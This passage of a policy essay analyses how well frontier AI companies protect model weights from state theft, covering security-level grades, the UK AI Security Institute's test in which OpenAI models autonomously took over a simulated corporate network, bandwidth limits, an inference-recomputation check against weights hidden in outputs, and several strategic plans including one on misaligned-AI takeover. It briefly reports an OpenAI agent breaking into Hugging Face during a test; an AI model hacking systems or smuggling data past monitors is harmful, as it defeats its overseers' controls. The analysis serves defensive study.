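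These scores measure written commitments across all kinds of catastrophic risk, so a score of 35 percent does not mean that a company has a third of the security it needs. They are still relevant to theft because, without a stated limit on acceptable risk, outsiders cannot tell whether SL3 complies with a company's policy.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report* (2025) found similar weaknesses. Its reviewers thought that Meta had set its trigger for protective measures too high, and that xAI had not explained what it would do when a model crossed a threshold. More companies had brought in outside evaluators, but the reviewers called these evaluations "far from independent". Most of the evaluations also tested what models could do rather than whether someone could steal them.

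California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish how they secure unreleased model weights. It sets no minimum level of security, so a company can comply by accurately describing protection that would not stop a state from stealing them.

### Why companies stay near SL3

Better security slows research. According to Mehta, Rosen told the Financial Times that the companies would have to isolate systems from outside networks, tighten control over suppliers and restrict employees' access. Each of these measures makes it harder for researchers to try an idea quickly, share code or use a new tool.

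Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on the size of the lead. Suppose stronger security slows the leader's research by 10 percent, or 1.2 months of progress a year. In the earlier example with a real lead of eight months, China gained seven months by stealing the newest unreleased model. On average, the security measures would then save more of the lead than they used up if they reduced the yearly chance of such a theft by more than 17 percentage points (1.2 ÷ 7). With a real lead of 20 months, a theft gained China 19 months, so a reduction of slightly over 6 points would be enough. A longer lead therefore justifies a larger slowdown in return for security.

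A company may weigh the slowdown differently, because its closest competitor is often American. If it lost 1.2 months a year, it could lose first place in the market even if the national position against China improved. This is the collective action problem that Anthropic describes, and it applies to preventing theft as well as to safety testing.

Wide access makes the gap harder to close. Hundreds of researchers may need to train, test or modify a model, and thousands of other staff and contractors may use it. A developer's security therefore also depends on the companies that employ its contractors. For example, contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to obtain a key that gave access to Mythos Preview for about two weeks, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

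Cloud and chip suppliers pose the same insider risk on a larger scale. A state that could not recruit someone at the developer could try a data-centre technician, a maker of network equipment or the company that supplies the chips' software. The developer can encrypt stored weights, but the chips have to use them when the model runs, so protecting them at that point depends heavily on hardware that somebody else designed.

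Much of the loss from a theft also falls on people other than the victim. Let Δp be the reduction in the chance of theft that a security measure brings, and C its cost, including slower research:

the company gains if Δp × (its own loss) > C

society gains if Δp × (its own loss + everyone else's loss) > C

Suppose a security measure costs $3 billion and reduces the chance of theft from 30 to 10 percent. If a theft would cost the company $10 billion and everyone else $40 billion, the measure saves the company $2 billion on average and society as a whole $10 billion. A company thinking only of its own profits would not buy it. These figures are invented, but the difference between the company's losses and society's is likely to be large when the thief is an intelligence service, because a government that keeps a stolen model for hacking or weapons research takes few customers from its developer.

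A state can also choose which company to steal from. Suppose three American companies have equally good models, and a state has a 50 percent chance of stealing from each of them in a year. If the chances are independent, the state gets at least one model 87.5 percent of the time. If one company improves its security and cuts its own risk to 10 percent, the state still succeeds 77.5 percent of the time. If all three make the same improvement, it succeeds 27 percent of the time. The first company to improve therefore pays the full cost of its own security but does little to protect the national lead until the others follow.

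This is a good argument for Neuberger's proposal that the government should require more. It is less convincing as an excuse for one company to do nothing, because the example assumes that the three models are equally valuable. When one company has a model that its competitors lack, as Anthropic did for two months with Mythos Preview, its own security determines how much of that advantage a state can steal.

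Rosen also wants the government to give companies classified threat assessments and specialist help. Companies would then learn which methods foreign agencies are using, which they cannot easily find out on their own. But government involvement alone would not make a company safe. AsiaOne's *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026) describes suspected Chinese break-ins at several American agencies, including break-ins to sensitive networks used by the CIA and FBI.

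### How far the grades can be trusted

RAND designed the security levels as goals for companies, and no official body certifies that a company has reached one. Two competent reviewers could grade the same company differently, especially if it has strong software security but weaker physical security. The phrase "at or just below SL3" doesn't identify which of the nine groups of attack routes kept the companies from a higher level, so outsiders cannot tell whether the companies need a few months of work or a new kind of data centre.

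The Financial Times report's sources may have their own reasons for talking. An official who wants regulation, a security firm that wants contracts and a worried employee could each describe the same review differently. Rosen gave her name, which makes the report more credible, but she has been warning about this problem for years and has not published a test that others could repeat.

When companies assess themselves, they can miss risks that nobody thought to include. Anthropic later wrote that its February 2026 risk report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". Contractors had been using those platforms with biological safeguards turned off since May 2025. After discovering the problem, the company raised its assessment of the risk from "very low" to "low". This was a failure to control how people used the models, not a theft of weights, but a security review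 can miss a route to theft in the same way.

The companies may be better protected than their grades suggest, because good defenders keep some of their methods secret and an assessor without internal access cannot give credit for them. In 2024 Anthropic's listed plans included fake model weights to trap intruders and regular searches for listening devices. The fake weights work only if a thief does not know where they are, so the company has good reason not to explain them to reviewers or the public.

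Companies have also hired people who know how intelligence services work. Constantin's *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (2026) reports that OpenAI has recruited from the CIA and that in August 2025 it made Aristedes Mahairas, an FBI veteran of nearly 24 years, its head of corporate security. Anthropic has hired former intelligence staff to look for risks among its own employees. Companies restrict access to their offices too. OpenAI separates parts of its offices with turnstiles and "tented spaces", and at Meta even senior vice-presidents need prior approval to visit the Superintelligence Lab's building. Some of these measures may be too recent to have affected a security review.

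The scale can also make a company look weaker than it is. Because the levels are cumulative, a company could have several SL4 defences and still miss SL3 because of one gap. A company that falls short of SL4 would also still stop most individual SL4-class attacks if each had a 30 percent chance of working.

But a state can try more than once. If five independent attempts each had a 30 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed is 83 percent. Detecting the first attempt could lower that figure a lot, because the company would investigate and close the route. A plan that depends on staying ahead therefore needs companies to detect failed attacks as well as prevent successful ones, and the grades are very little evidence of how often companies detect them.

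The security details a company keeps secret can include weaknesses as well as strengths. Anthropic staff who know about its traps, its former intelligence officers and the six missing caveats still put capable states outside the scope of its protection. Undisclosed defences may explain why the company objects to being placed below SL3, but they are unlikely to add a whole level of protection beyond what it claims.

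## Tests of attack and defence

RAND defined its security levels by the human attackers each level should stop. SL4, for example, should stop about 100 specialists working for a year. AI models can now do some of those specialists' work cheaply. Researchers have recently tested both attack and defence, but none of the tests involved a state attacking a real AI company.

### The Zero Energy test

In a test published on 1 December 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute told three OpenAI models to take control of the research systems in a simulated company network, then left them to work alone. The institute had spent five months building the network, called Zero Energy, with help from the American security company SpecterOps. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design, according to *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026).

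Zero Energy imitates a company that does sensitive commercial research, so it resembles an AI laboratory more than most test networks do. In earlier tests, the AI Security Institute planted a weak route for models to find, but it planted none in this one, according to its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The times and costs below come from Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

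| Model | Successful attempts | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest success took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. It succeeded twelve times in a row, which doesn't prove that it always succeeds, but a model with a 78 percent success rate would do that only about one time in 20.

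In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the AI Security Institute's easier network, which did contain a planted route. It succeeded in three of ten attempts, and the institute thought the task would take a person 20 hours. The two Astra models also worked in a way the institute had not seen before in these tests. They treated the network as a research problem, tested their own hypotheses and built tools as they needed them.

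Several conditions made the task easier than a real break-in. The institute tested the models without the safeguards that OpenAI applies in public use. Automated protection was running, but nobody watched the network or responded to alarms. One standard Windows protection was off, and the software lacked recent patches. A setup mistake also let the models reach internal systems from the start, although they had no login credentials.

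Because of that mistake, the models in effect started with a foothold in the network, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The result is therefore strong evidence that they can take over a carefully built network from a foothold, but weaker evidence that they can get in from outside. The institute plans to test the two separately. It calls its results "a floor, not a ceiling" because better tools, more money or a human partner could improve on them.

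A good security team might have caught GPT-6.2 Astra during its 15 hours of work. But Microsoft took about seven weeks to notice Russian hackers in its email, and a company that slow would have discovered the model long after it finished. The models also only had to gain control of the research systems, while a weight thief would then have to move a very large file out of the network.

### From a test network to a real laboratory

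Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI developers and their models, evaluated GPT-6 Astra on real software and hardware. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model succeeded on 63 percent of easy challenges, 30 percent of medium ones and 39 percent of hard ones. GPT-5.6 Sol had succeeded on 14, 15 and 17 percent, respectively. Neither model solved any challenge in the hardest category, "Elite".

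OpenAI rates both Astra models "Critical" for hacking ability. It gives this rating to a model that can, without human help, either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world systems, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. The British test is evidence of the second ability. Irregular's results leave room for doubt about the first, at least for GPT-6 Astra, which may still be unable to break into the best-protected parts of a laboratory.

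In September 2026, the security firm Hacktron used Anthropic's Claude to break into OpenAI, with OpenAI's permission. OpenAI is a working company with real users and much more software than Zero Energy had, so this is more direct evidence that current models can help outsiders get into a laboratory. An intruder would still need to take several more steps to steal the weights, which developers guard more closely than most of their systems.

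Access to the model is a bigger obstacle for an attacker than money. RAND's SL3 attacker has up to $1 million to spend, enough for nearly 6,000 runs at $168 each. But OpenAI offers the less restricted version only to approved security users and monitors what they do. A foreign intelligence service would have to get past those controls or use its own model.

The second option may not take long. *OpenAI五小时攻破最难“黑客考题”* (陈, 2026) reports that the NCSC expects open-weight models with similar hacking ability by 2027, because such models usually trail the frontier by four to six months. Chinese models could take longer, since in July they were further behind in hacking than in most other skills. Stealing the weights would remove the delay, and the thief could then use the stolen model to help steal its successor.

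### Whether AI helps attackers or defenders more

Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, argued in September that attackers can use AI more freely than defenders. Martin (2026) summarises his reasoning in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*. An attacking program can check whether it has succeeded, because the attack either works or fails. A defending program often can't, and its mistakes can shut down the systems it is supposed to protect, so people have to weigh each defensive action, which takes time.

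At that point, software makers were issuing patches at record rates and officials had not seen a comparable rise in attacks. By 24 November, the NCSC had seen "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). None of the weaknesses involved were new. The attacks mainly harmed organisations that had neglected basic precautions, which a leading AI company should not have done.

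Defenders are also fixing flaws much faster. The Linux kernel project, which maintains the core of an operating system that most data centres use, patched more than a thousand flaws in one month, according to Martin (2026) in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*. Yet the head of the NCSC still warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents, because attackers can exploit a flaw until each user installs the fix.

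Unlike most defenders, AI laboratories can use their newest models to search their own systems for flaws months before outsiders have anything as good. This does not protect them against a bribed employee or a compromised supplier, and they also take unusual risks by giving AI agents wide access to their own systems. In July, for example, an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face during a security test that OpenAI was running, according to Semafor's *OpenAI agent hacks another AI startup in security test* (2026). The specialists whom Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked better rules for what agents may do as the field's third most important need.

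For now, AI probably helps a state attacking a laboratory more than it helps the laboratory, provided the state has a model nearly as good as the laboratory's. The state needs only one of many attempts to succeed, while the laboratory has to test each fix before using it. Laboratories therefore need defences that still work after an attacker gets in.

### Limits on outgoing data

One such defence is the hardware limit on outgoing data that RAND recommends:

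days needed to copy the model = model size ÷ data allowed out per day

Under the one-megabit cap mentioned earlier, which allows roughly 10 gigabytes a day, copying a one-terabyte model from a research cluster takes about 100 days. The company has that long to notice the copying, since an incomplete copy is nearly useless.

The delay also makes the stolen model older. In the earlier example with a real lead of eight months, a thief who needed one month to get the newest unreleased model running gained seven months. If copying takes another 3.3 months, the gain falls to 3.7 months.

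A thief can recover part of that by compressing the file. Storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16 cuts the file to a quarter of its size and usually makes the model only slightly worse. Copying would then take 25 days, and the thief would gain 6.2 months.

A strict limit on outgoing data is much harder to apply where the model serves customers, because developers may need to send hundreds of gigabytes of answers a day from those data centres. At 1,000 gigabytes a day, a thief who could use the whole connection could copy a terabyte of weights in one day. Limiting the connection also doesn't stop someone from carrying a drive out of the building.

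### Checking answers by recomputing them

A thief who controls the servers that answer customers could hide pieces of the weights in ordinary-looking answers. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) designed a check for this in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*. One of them works at Anthropic.

At each step, a language model gives every possible next token a probability, and the software picks one using random numbers generated from a starting value, called a seed. The check repeats this calculation on a separate, trusted computer with the same model, prompt and seed, which should pick the same tokens. To hide data in the output, the thief has to send tokens other than the ones the seed would produce, and comparing the two outputs exposes the changes.

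The comparison can't require an exact match because rounding differences between chips sometimes change a legitimate answer, usually where two tokens are nearly tied. Rinberg and colleagues therefore estimate how likely each token was, given those differences, and flag the ones that are too unlikely. A thief who wants to avoid detection can hide data only in the near-ties, which have room for very little. The trusted computer can process a finished answer all at once, which is typically three to ten times as fast as generating it again.

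Rinberg and colleagues tested four open-weight models. On the largest, with 30 billion parameters, the thief could use less than 0.5 percent of the outgoing traffic to carry stolen weights. For a one-terabyte model and 1,000 gigabytes of traffic a day, that lengthens the theft from about one day to more than 200 days. In the example with an eight-month lead, the thief would then gain less than half a month. With a real lead of 20 months, the thief would still gain about 12 months.

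Commercial success weakens this protection. 1,000 gigabytes is roughly 250 billion tokens, at about four bytes per token. If a service had four times as much traffic, a thief could extract the model in 50 days, or in less than two weeks if they also compressed the file to a quarter of its size. The largest model in the test was also much smaller than Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters.

False alarms could also be a problem. Rinberg and colleagues give a false-alarm rate below 1 percent in their abstract and 0.01 percent in their list of results. If these rates are per token, 250 billion tokens a day would produce up to 2.5 billion false alarms at the first rate and 25 million at the second. An operator could not investigate even 25 million one by one, and would have to look for servers with unusually many.

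The method defends only against slow theft through customer traffic, not against theft of a copy from a backup. It also requires the checking computer to stay out of the thief's control. But as one layer among several, it would make this slow theft much less attractive. Rinberg and colleagues intend it to help companies move from SL3 to SL4 and to serve as a basis for SL5.

### Sealed hardware and proven software

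Confidential computing protects weights while the chips are using them, when encrypting the stored file no longer helps. It keeps them in a sealed area of the hardware that the rest of the computer cannot read. The specialists Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked it fourth in importance.

In October 2025, researchers including teams at Georgia Tech and Purdue University showed that a person with physical access could extract secrets from the sealed areas of current server processors, using equipment costing less than $1,000. A state could get that access by recruiting a data-centre technician.

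The specialists ranked a tamper-resistant module for weights eighth. Such a module could keep the usable weights inside a sealed unit, let only prompts in and answers out, and erase its keys if someone opened it. Engineers still have to design and build it. A large model runs across many chips, so the seal would have to enclose a rack of equipment instead of a single processor, and engineers would need a safe way to repair the equipment.

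Formal verification, which ranked ninth, aims to remove flaws from the software around the weights. Programmers write a mathematical proof that a program has some property, and another program checks the proof. This has usually been far too slow for ordinary software; proving the core of the seL4 operating system took 20 person-years. But in October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, in some cases after fixing bugs it had found.

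These proofs cover only the properties that someone chose to state. One result, for example, shows that certain test programs cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. Even a perfect proof would not stop an authorised employee from misusing the program, or correct a flaw in the chip. The best early use of such proofs would be on small, critical programs, such as the one that enforces the limit on outgoing data. Better AI would help attackers little against those programs, because a correct proof rules out the flaws it covers.

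Some of the people who produced the ranking have a commercial interest in it. Gekker and two other authors work for Irregular, which sells security tests and audits, and another author co-founded a company whose products match the recommendation on formal verification. RAND had independent reviewers check for bias. The module is less closely tied to either company's business than audits and formal verification are.

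### How soon SL5 could exist

The SL5 Task Force works on designs and recommendations for protection against the most capable states, so that AI companies can adopt SL5 quickly when they need it. So far it has published draft recommendations.

Estimates of the time needed range from about three years to five or more. RAND estimated about five years, and participants in Dean's second poll gave slightly less than even odds that the work would be done for a very large computing cluster in three. A company that began serious work in December 2026 would finish at the end of 2029 on the shorter estimate and at the end of 2031 on the longer one, both too late for Anthropic's 2028 target.

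The cost is less clear than the time, because it depends on what a company already has. A developer could include shielding, separate networks and sealed hardware in the plans for a new data centre, but might have to rebuild an old one to add them. Custom chips take years to design and make, so extra money cannot shorten every part of the work.

Attackers will improve in the meantime. The AI Security Institute tracks the length of hacking tasks that models can complete with 80 percent reliability, measured by how long the tasks take a skilled human. In November 2025 it estimated that this length doubled every eight months, but by February 2026 it had revised the estimate to 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Newer models have beaten even that trend. Over three years, the two rates would make the tasks about 23 or 200 times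 longer. Growth may not continue at either rate for that long, but a company that designs its security to stop 2026 models is likely to finish too late.

Some specialists, including several of those RAND interviewed, doubt that any company can protect weights from a determined state. Their case is strong for weights in daily use, because thousands of chips have to read them, technicians have to repair those chips, and the company has to distribute a new version every few months. Each of these gives a patient intelligence service another chance to steal them.

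Secrets in daily use can still be hard to steal. Banks and the companies that vouch for websites use signing keys all day inside sealed modules that never release them. These keys are tiny and need only one small device, whereas weights need a data centre. But the size of weights also helps the defender, because a thief could leak a key in a fraction of a second but would need days or months to leak a terabyte of weights.

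Sealed hardware also does not stop an intruder from using a secret without removing it. In 2011, intruders used the systems of the Dutch company DigiNotar to issue more than 500 false website certificates. An intruder in an AI laboratory could similarly run the model there and take away only its answers.

The sceptics are probably right that no one can guarantee that weights will stay secret for years, but a plan that depends on staying ahead may not need them to stay secret that long. If a theft takes six months and each model is out of date after eight months, the thief gains little from each theft. The plan still fails if the thief finds a way to steal the newest model quickly, just before the leader pauses.

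### What strong protection costs a lead

Strict security slows research, and too much of it would use up the lead it protects. If security removes a fraction s of the leader's normal speed and the follower works at relative speed r, the lead grows only while:

1 − s > r

At r = 0.6, an 18-month lead normally grows by 4.8 months a year. Slowing the leader by 20 percent halves that growth, and a 40 percent slowdown stops it. At r = 0.9, a 10 percent slowdown is enough to stop the lead growing. If the leader hid more of its work, a follower that depends on copying would also slow down, so the leader could accept somewhat stricter security against that kind of rival.

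A company that took its best model off the public internet would also lose revenue that pays for chips. It could reduce this loss by isolating only its unreleased models, whose theft would do the most damage to its lead.

Secrecy also makes outside scrutiny harder. The AI Security Institute was able to test GPT-6.2 Astra before its release because OpenAI gave the institute a version without safeguards. A developer that restricted its newest model to a small cleared group might learn less about what the model could do. It could bring testers into the secure building, as it would auditors, but fewer people would take part and they could publish less. If a lead is meant to gain time for safety work, keeping most safety researchers away from the model wastes some of that time.

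Fewer employees would know enough to object to a dangerous decision, and those who knew would have more trouble raising it with anyone outside the company. Foreign governments would also find it harder to see whether the company had paused, so they would have less reason to pause themselves.

SL5 would probably also make companies dependent on a government. Gekker and colleagues recommend that governments share classified intelligence about threats, help pay for protection that companies cannot justify commercially, and support staff vetting. Each of these measures would help against a foreign intelligence service. But a government that supplies the guards, the clearances and part of the money can also press the company to speed up, or to give its military access first.

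How serious this is depends on the plan. A democratic-lead plan already needs governments to take part, and some public control may be welcome. A plan that relies on one careful company could fail if that company no longer decides when to stop. Under a lead-then-share plan, putting weights in other countries' data centres would expose them to more thieves. The leader could keep the weights at home and offer remote access instead, but its partners would then have to trust it not to cut them off.

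## What independently written plans say about theft

Anyone who proposes to gain time by staying ahead has to decide how much of that time to spend on security. Four widely read texts from 2024 and 2025 propose ways to handle the race to powerful AI. Their authors wrote in their own names, not for a company or a government, though some of them worked for AI companies. Five questions help to judge how openly they deal with theft:

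1. How long a lead does the plan need?
2. Does the author name theft by states as a way to lose the lead?
3. Does the author describe how well laboratories protect their work now?
4. What remains of the plan if that protection fails?
5. How long would it take to close the security gap, and what would it cost?

The most important thing about a plan is how much of it would remain after a theft. A plan that relies on protection nobody has built can still be useful if its author has prepared for failure. *We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans* calls on AI companies to publish what they will do if a step in their main plan fails. But being open about this doesn't make a plan good, and an essay written to persuade may leave out things its author has considered.

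### Secrets before weights

Aschenbrenner's essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024) treats it as a real possibility that AI will match human experts by about 2027 and that superintelligence will follow soon afterwards. In *Lock Down the Labs*, the essay on security, he wants the United States to keep a lead of one to two years over China, which would leave "a reasonable margin to get safety right". The leader could, for example, spend an extra six months making sure that superintelligence does what people want. With a lead of only one or two months, he expects a breakneck race with no room for safety.

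Aschenbrenner wanted companies to protect their research secrets before their model weights. He thought China would gain little from stealing GPT-4's weights, but that companies were already developing the methods behind much stronger systems. He estimated that only a few dozen people at each laboratory need to know the details of a breakthrough, so a company could vet and monitor them closely. He pointed to trading firms, which stay profitable even though an employee could give away their most valuable ideas in an hour's conversation.

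Aschenbrenner also gives a historical case in which secrecy worked. In 1940, the physicist Enrico Fermi reluctantly agreed not to publish measurements showing that graphite was suitable for a nuclear reactor. The next year a German physicist measured graphite wrongly and had no published figure to check against, and the German project chose heavy water instead. Aschenbrenner thinks this doomed the German bomb. The project also had far less money and staff than the American one, so secrecy was probably only one cause of its failure.

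In the essay, Aschenbrenner compares AI companies' security in 2024 to that of a "random startup" and notes that Google DeepMind placed itself at the bottom of its own five-step scale. Companies near SL3 in 2026 are better protected than that. He also quotes the investor Marc Andreessen, who assumed that China was downloading all American AI research and code every night. Andreessen gave no evidence in that passage, and Chinese models were weak at hacking two years later, which is hard to reconcile with such complete access.

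If China stole a model that could automate AI research, Aschenbrenner writes, "Any lead the US had would vanish." The United States would then have to race and accept enormous risks. If the security work were unfinished when such a model arrived, he gives the country only two options: press ahead, which would hand the model to China, or wait, which might cost it the lead. Leaving out other options is reasonable in an essay meant to make people prevent the theft, but racing is the only course he describes for a government that fails to prevent it.

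Aschenbrenner expects weight security to take years and to need isolated data centres, cleared staff and government help. An unnamed security expert told him that China could probably steal the weights even after a private crash programme, and that only something like a government project could bring the risk below 10 percent. He argues that it is better to keep 90 percent of American progress secret than to work at full speed and have all of it stolen.

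The comparison is too favourable to security, because theft would rarely take everything and security would never stop every leak. But the argument still works with weaker assumptions:

progress that stays secret = research speed × (1 − share that leaks)

Suppose half of a company's progress leaks. Extra security that slows the company by 10 percent would still increase the amount of progress that doesn't leak, provided it cuts the leaking share to below about 44 percent.

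Aschenbrenner's forecast has held up less well. In June 2024 he predicted that American companies would leak the key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months. DeepSeek soon matched o1 with reinforcement learning, one of the methods he named, but there is no public evidence that it stole the method. He also expected American laboratories to be years ahead if they kept their secrets. Since rivals can rediscover methods this quickly, even excellent security might not have produced the lead he wanted.

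### Does the warning invite the theft?

*Against Aschenbrenner* (Deogin, 2024) argues that Aschenbrenner's essay series helps to create the dangerous world it describes. Deogin draws on Nathan Sears, who argued that states failed to remove the great threats of the twentieth century because they put national security ahead of humanity's security. If influential Americans present AI as the weapon that will decide the next war, Chinese officials have more reason to treat it as one and to steal it.

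A passage in Aschenbrenner's own essay supports this objection. He calls it a "saving grace" that Chinese leaders probably did not yet fully believe in the technology, and so had not begun their most extreme spying. Publishing an essay that explains why they should believe in it seems to risk changing that.

Aschenbrenner argues that speaking out is justified because intelligence services will notice anyway, and that protecting weights takes years, so a country that waits for the spying to intensify will start too late. His point about timing is persuasive. American companies advertise their ambitions themselves, and DeepSeek's success in January 2025 gave Beijing better evidence of what AI could do than any essay. Deogin's objection is stronger against a government project that seeks superiority than against better security. RAND warned about the same weaknesses in 2024 without calling for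 a race.

### Security on one laboratory's to-do list

Sam Bowman's *The Checklist* (2024) sets out what Anthropic, or a developer like it, would have to achieve for the arrival of superhuman AI to go well. Bowman led a safety research group at Anthropic, but he presented the list as his own view and said most colleagues would disagree with some major points. He divides the future into three periods: before AI can replace people in all remote work, after it can, and after it becomes broadly superhuman.

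He does not say how many months of lead the developer needs. Staying close to the frontier is "perhaps our top priority" in the first period, within strict safety limits, because good safety research requires access to the best models. His plan is less fragile than Aschenbrenner's because if a thief caught up with Anthropic, its researchers would still have their own model to study.

But Bowman also wants the company to be ready to stop development until it has adequate safeguards, with no guarantee of how long that will take. He discusses the financial cost of such a pause but not what the company should do if a state steals its model just before or during one.

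Bowman does mention theft by states. He wants the first models that can replace remote workers to be protected against all but the most sophisticated state attacks. By the end of the second period of his plan, he says, the company must be able to withstand top-priority operations by the most advanced states, because he expects the weights to be among the most sought-after resources in history. He also recommends investing early in protecting algorithmic secrets, "if only as practice".

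He doesn't grade Anthropic's 2024 security or give a date for reaching the highest standard. He thinks protection against most state attacks is roughly the most the company could manage without seriously disrupting its work. The next step would probably include cutting systems off from outside networks, with "dramatic restrictions" on most researchers. *Implications of the AI security gap* also says that state-proof security would slow safety research a lot, along with everything else.

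The main security criticism of *The Checklist* was about timing. A commenter on the Alignment Forum's copy argued that companies need SL5 as soon as AI makes researchers who improve AI software more than five times as productive. Bowman wants comparable protection later in the same period, so the difference may be only months, but those are the months when a stolen model would speed up a rival most. The commenter also suggested moving to something stronger within a year of reaching SL5, and floated a policy of keeping the chance of theft below 5 percent. The commenter thought Bowman was in effect assuming that capable attackers would eventually steal the company's current secrets, an assumption the commenter shared but found scary.

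In a discussion on *Ryan Greenblatt's Shortform*, another forum user thought that Anthropic's ASL-3 security was defensible for models that might help people make weapons but too weak for models that speed up AI research. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy that Bowman relied on, but the new version still does not commit the company to reaching SL4 unilaterally.

### Spending a short lead

In October 2025, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt published "Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk", which sorts plans for keeping control of AI by how much political will and lead time there is. He and Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project later drafted a detailed roadmap for Plan C. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap*, by another writer, summarises that roadmap.

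Plan C assumes that a responsible company leads by one to 12 months and will make large sacrifices to reduce the risk of an AI takeover. The company keeps improving its models until they could take over both AI development and safety research if they were trustworthy. It then pauses and uses most of its lead to make them trustworthy. Finally, it hands the work over to the AIs, keeping some of its lead so that they can proceed carefully. Greenblatt and Larsen write that a takeover by misaligned AI is arguably the most likely outcome of the plan.

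Greenblatt and Larsen also discuss what to do if security is bad and China makes most of its progress with leaked models and methods. If American companies coordinate well, they say, an early slowdown is "basically free", because it would also slow China. They suggest that the companies might simply advance at the speed China could manage by itself.

Gan's model of a follower that copies the leader offers a way to check this. Suppose a leader is six months ahead of a follower that would need 12 months to catch up if the leader stopped, and the leader needs another 12 months of full-speed work to reach the point where it plans to pause. If the leader works at full speed and then pauses, the follower reaches that point after 24 months. If the leader works at half speed, it gets there after 24 months and can pause for about seven more, so people have 31 months to prepare. A follower that did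 all its own work at 0.6 times the leader's full speed would arrive after 30 months in both cases, so the leader would gain no time by slowing down early.

To use this advice, a leading company would have to know how much of China's progress came from leaks. If it overestimated the share, it would give away part of its lead for nothing. The advice also fits a steady leak better than a single theft. If a state stole the newest weights just before the pause, the company's lead would shrink to the time the state needed to put them to use.

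Some of the roadmap's other options need little or no lead. The company could stop, let its rivals overtake it, and give them its safety research. Greenblatt and Larsen doubt that chief executives would accept this. They also expect competitors to adopt good safety methods only if the methods take few resources. Still, safety research keeps its value after a theft, because the leader can share it with the thief.

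The summary lists leaked models and methods as a cause of Chinese progress and says that AI projects lack the security to stop outsiders from corrupting a model's goals. It does not grade security or say how long improving it would take or how much that would cost.

Greenblatt also helped write *AI 2040: Plan A*, a six-author proposal for a deal between the United States and China, according to Tremlett's *AI 2040* (2026). *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes terms under which the data centres that train frontier models would publish their designs and training methods, and companies in several countries would reach similar levels of ability. If the deal collapsed, each side could destroy computing power that the other had added since signing it. With training methods public, spies would have few secrets about them left to steal, but stolen weights would still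 save the thief the cost of training.

A METR staff member objects in *Total research transparency would be nice* that the United States would have to give up a huge part of its lead over China. The staff member expects a more limited system based on outside auditors. Kokotajlo told Semafor that his group does not oppose growth, but that people must avoid the risks of AI to enjoy its benefits. His reply does not address the concern about losing the lead.

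### A strategy that expects spies

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that no country could hold a decisive lead in AI peacefully. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI before joining Meta. They criticise an American congressional commission's proposal for a "Manhattan Project" to build superintelligence. They say China could see the site by satellite and would attack or sabotage the project rather than wait for the United States to dominate China or lose control of its AI.

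Hendrycks and colleagues describe a standoff they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which no state dares to race for dominance because each knows that its rivals can disable any project that threatens them. A rival would start with spying and could move on to hidden sabotage, open cyberattacks, missile strikes on data centres and finally a wider conflict. They place weight theft at the same stage of escalation as hidden sabotage.

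Unlike sabotage, which can stop a dangerous project, theft leaves the project running and gives a second country the same model. This helps a state that fears domination, because it restores some balance. It does much less for a state that fears the leader will lose control of its AI, since the thief may now start a dangerous project of its own.

Hendrycks and colleagues write that one unknown flaw in the iPhone or in Slack, the workplace messaging service, is enough to spy on projects at most companies. They call security against superpowers "implausible". They say it could take years of extreme effort, would drive away many of the Chinese researchers American companies depend on, and could make rivals more likely to attack.

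They answer the objection that a government could put its data centres out of reach underground. Building there could take three to five times as long and cost several hundred billion dollars, and hackers and dishonest employees could still get in. This is a good reply for the next few years, but a government that believed its survival was at stake might build underground anyway.

They would instead protect weights against well-funded terrorists and against employees who believe that everyone should have the model. They fear a public release more than a theft by a superpower, because terrorists could use a released model to make biological weapons and nobody could recall it. But a state that steals a model may guard its copy badly, which would give terrorists another place to steal it from. The British test in which GPT-6.2 Astra took over a network for $168 supports the claim that rivals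 can get into each other's projects, but it also suggests that terrorists may need less skill in future, because small groups may one day have tools that only states have now.

### The answers compared

| | Aschenbrenner | Bowman | Greenblatt and Larsen, Plan C | Hendrycks and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead needed | One to two years | Near the frontier; no figure | One to 12 months | None |
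| Theft by states | The main danger | A danger that grows with capability | A possible source of China's progress | Expected |
| Protection now | Very poor | No grade | Inadequate; no grade | Easy to penetrate |
| After a theft | A race with no safety margin | Not stated | Match China's own pace if it relies on leaks | Deterrence continues |
| Time and cost of closing the gap | Years, a government project and slower research | No time; severe limits on researchers | Not stated | Years and a loss of foreign talent |

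All four plans mention theft by states, but only the strategy proposed by Hendrycks and colleagues would largely survive a single theft, because it doesn't depend on a secure lead. It does depend on rival governments judging correctly when to attack and going no further than sabotage.

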